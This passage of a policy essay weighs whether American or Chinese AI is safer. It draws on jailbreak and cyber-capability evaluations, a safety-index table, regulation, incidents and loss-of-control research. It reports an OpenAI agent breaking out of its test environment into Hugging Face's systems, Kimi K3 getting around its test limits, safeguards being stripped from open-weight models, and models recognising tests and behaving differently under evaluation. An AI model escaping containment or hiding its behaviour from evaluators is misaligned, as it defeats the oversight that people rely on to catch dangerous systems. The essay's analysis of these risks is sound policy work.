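A company can do that only if it runs the model itself. The leading Chinese models have mostly been open-weight, which means anyone can download them, run them privately and strip out the safeguards. Tech Policy Press concludes that Beijing did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. American companies keep their best models closed. Much of the difference in criminal misuse therefore comes from a decision about how to release models, which either country could change without doing any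 more safety engineering.

A criminal in Ohio can download a Chinese model today, even though American companies are ahead. So the weak safeguards on Chinese models are a reason to worry about their release, but they don't show that the world would be safer if the United States built superintelligence first.

American models also have more dangerous abilities for their safeguards to contain. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

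| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares abilities and does not show that the Chinese model is the safer product. But it does show that more harm could follow if a criminal stole a leading American model or got past its safeguards.

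### Censorship and surveillance

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. This is a fair test of Chinese propaganda, but it doesn't measure whether American models repeat their own government's narratives. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

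The measured difference between the countries here is real and has a clear political cause. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, explains that China's early AI rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the state's existing controls on information. This supports the institutional argument for trusting democracies more. It is much weaker evidence about other dangers, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese politics is no more likely than others to escape its makers' control.

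The risk of surveillance is harder to test for, because the same image-recognition model can sort holiday photographs or track dissidents. Judging it requires looking at what governments do, and China's record in Xinjiang is a good reason for concern.

The American record on military use is not reassuring either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but said a human had made the final decision. The US government alleges that leading Chinese companies also have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. No public test compares how the two armed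 forces use AI.

### How careful the companies are

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its index in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six areas. An overall score of 4.0 would be an A, and anything below about 0.7 is an F. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas:

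| Company | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C− | F | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | F | F |
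| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies have an average score of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies 0.74. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese company. But the difference between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the difference between the two national averages, so anyone who wants the most careful developer to win has good reason to care which American company wins.

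The scores partly measure openness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, and they took the bottom four places. Answering it also counted as one of the 37 indicators. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly, although outsiders have little reason to trust tests they can't see. Six of the seven reviewers work at Western institutions, and the seventh, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether reviewers graded companies from their own country more generously.

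Other evidence supports the finding that American companies publish more. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for handling the most serious risks of advanced AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most were American and none was Chinese. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of the 31 had results by the day of release. These figures don't include a matching count for American models, and the Chinese companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

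Chinese practice then changed quickly. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of the most serious risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. A few companies' recent releases don't make up for years without disclosure, but American officials who still rely on the September count are using outdated evidence.

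### What the law requires

Chinese developers face more legal duties before they release a model. Sheehan describes China's AI rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing. The rules now cover labels for AI-generated content and strictly limit companion chatbots, which may not act as a minor's "virtual partner", according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that regulators also issued guidelines in May 2026 telling agent developers to better detect and block improper behaviour.

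China has fewer binding rules on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI but added no new legal requirements. Officials have announced plans for a broader AI law. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected their country's regulation and criticised the companies for leaving the problem to the government.

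The United States has no equivalent national system of registration. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An executive order of June 2026 started a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process voluntary and incomplete, and says no single agency is clearly in charge of evaluation. The federal government can still stop a release, as it did that same month when the Commerce Department used export-control powers to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch.

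None of these rules makes a release depend on an independent test of whether the developers might lose control of a system. The two countries do at least express similar concerns in writing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the executive order that was one of the main American sources.

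Companies can also abandon their written commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause by themselves if their AI came close to a dangerous threshold. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had not fulfilled them a year later, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

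### Incidents in American laboratories

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) credits the incident with starting the recent debate about safety. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models proved less useful for the work. Their tighter safeguards make them better at refusing criminals, but also hindered Hugging Face's investigation.

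Anthropic, which came first in the safety index, published a risk report in August that disclosed new concerns about alignment and an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed suicidal users. By December, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

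The longer list of known incidents involving American AI does not show that it is more dangerous, because the count also depends on how closely each country's systems are examined. According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, the UK AI Security Institute had published evaluations only of American systems until 2026, and the US government has tested Chinese models slowly and sporadically. For example, if evaluators discovered half of all serious incidents in American laboratories but only a tenth of those in Chinese ones, ten known American incidents and four known Chinese ones would imply true totals of about 20 and 40.

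Warnings have come from China too. Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment in August, and a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called agents' behaviour "untrustworthy".

Chinese laboratories may also have had fewer incidents because their models are less capable. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. If he is right, a clean record in China mostly shows that its models are behind, and it won't last as they improve.

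### Loss of control

No published test ranks the two countries on loss of control the way jailbreak tests rank them on criminal misuse. The closest evidence is the safety index, which shows weakness on both sides. Its best grade for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, was a D+. American-owned companies got the three best grades. All three Chinese companies failed, as did Meta and xAI.

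Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported in *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's measures of risk had risen severalfold. A laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control. These results describe trends or particular groups of models, so they can't show which country's AI is safer.

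The Chinese government has mentioned loss of control in its AI safety frameworks since 2024, and in the latest one, from September 2026, it warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. But the think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near future. The United States has a longer tradition of technical research on the problem, which Sheehan thinks could be valuable to China. He also says leading scientists in both countries don't know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. The American lead in research is therefore a reason to expect somewhat better odds of keeping AI under control, but nobody can say how much better.

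Some officials would distrust a good Chinese result even if there were one. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify discounting only the Chinese results, because advanced systems, including American ones, can often recognise a test.

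### Systems built in a hurry

Even a fair comparison of today's models would provide little evidence about the safety of superintelligence built during a race, because the systems would be different and their makers would have less time. The weakened promises to pause suggest that competition is already affecting the most careful companies.

A laboratory's skill can matter less than its schedule. Suppose a skilled laboratory finds half of the remaining dangerous faults in its AI with each month of testing, while a less skilled one finds a third:

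| Months of testing | Faults left, skilled laboratory | Faults left, less skilled laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 6 | 2% | 9% |

Given equal time, the skilled laboratory is always safer. But if it takes only one month, it leaves more faults than the other laboratory leaves in two. Tests of finished products reflect both skill and time, and they can't show how either laboratory would behave if it thought a rival was a few weeks from winning.

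Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead leaves time for safety work depends partly on the size of the lead. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in CAISI's tests. Eight months would allow a lot of extra testing, but the leading company's American competitors may be much closer behind it than its Chinese competitors.

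### How large a gap the measurements support

In the opening section's example, racing was worthwhile only if the own-rival gap was above 0.25, on a scale where 1 is catastrophe. The measurements alone can't support a gap close to that size. Suppose that, if developers keep control, the harm from criminal misuse would be 0.02 with American safeguards and 0.06 with Chinese ones. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 0.30 for American developers and 0.33 for Chinese developers, because Chinese safety research is less advanced.

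The expected harm is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314 if the United States is first, and 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.06 = 0.370 if China is. The gap is about 0.06. With the same figures for criminal misuse, it would reach 0.25 if Chinese developers had about a 54% chance of losing control. No existing test comes close to showing such a difference, but none rules it out.

These inputs are guesses, and they leave out misuse by governments, which tests of models hardly measure. Anyone who believes the gap is much larger therefore has to justify most of it by the character of the two states. That may be a good argument, but better jailbreak scores do little to support it.

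The most useful comparison would have the same evaluators test the strongest American and Chinese systems, including unreleased ones, for the risk of loss of control. The evaluators would need equal access to both countries' systems. They should compare models of similar ability as well as the best from each country. Otherwise a Chinese model might look safe only because it was too weak to cause trouble. They would also need to know how long each company had spent on testing and whether it had ever delayed a release because of the results.

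Neither government is likely to open its best laboratories to the other's inspectors soon. Britain's institute has now tested both American and Chinese models, so evaluators from third countries could start with released models. Sheehan proposes that Washington and Beijing share methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as evading human control, without waiting for a binding treaty. If both countries then ran the same tests on their own unreleased models and published the results, outsiders could at least check whether they were consistent with how the released models behaved.
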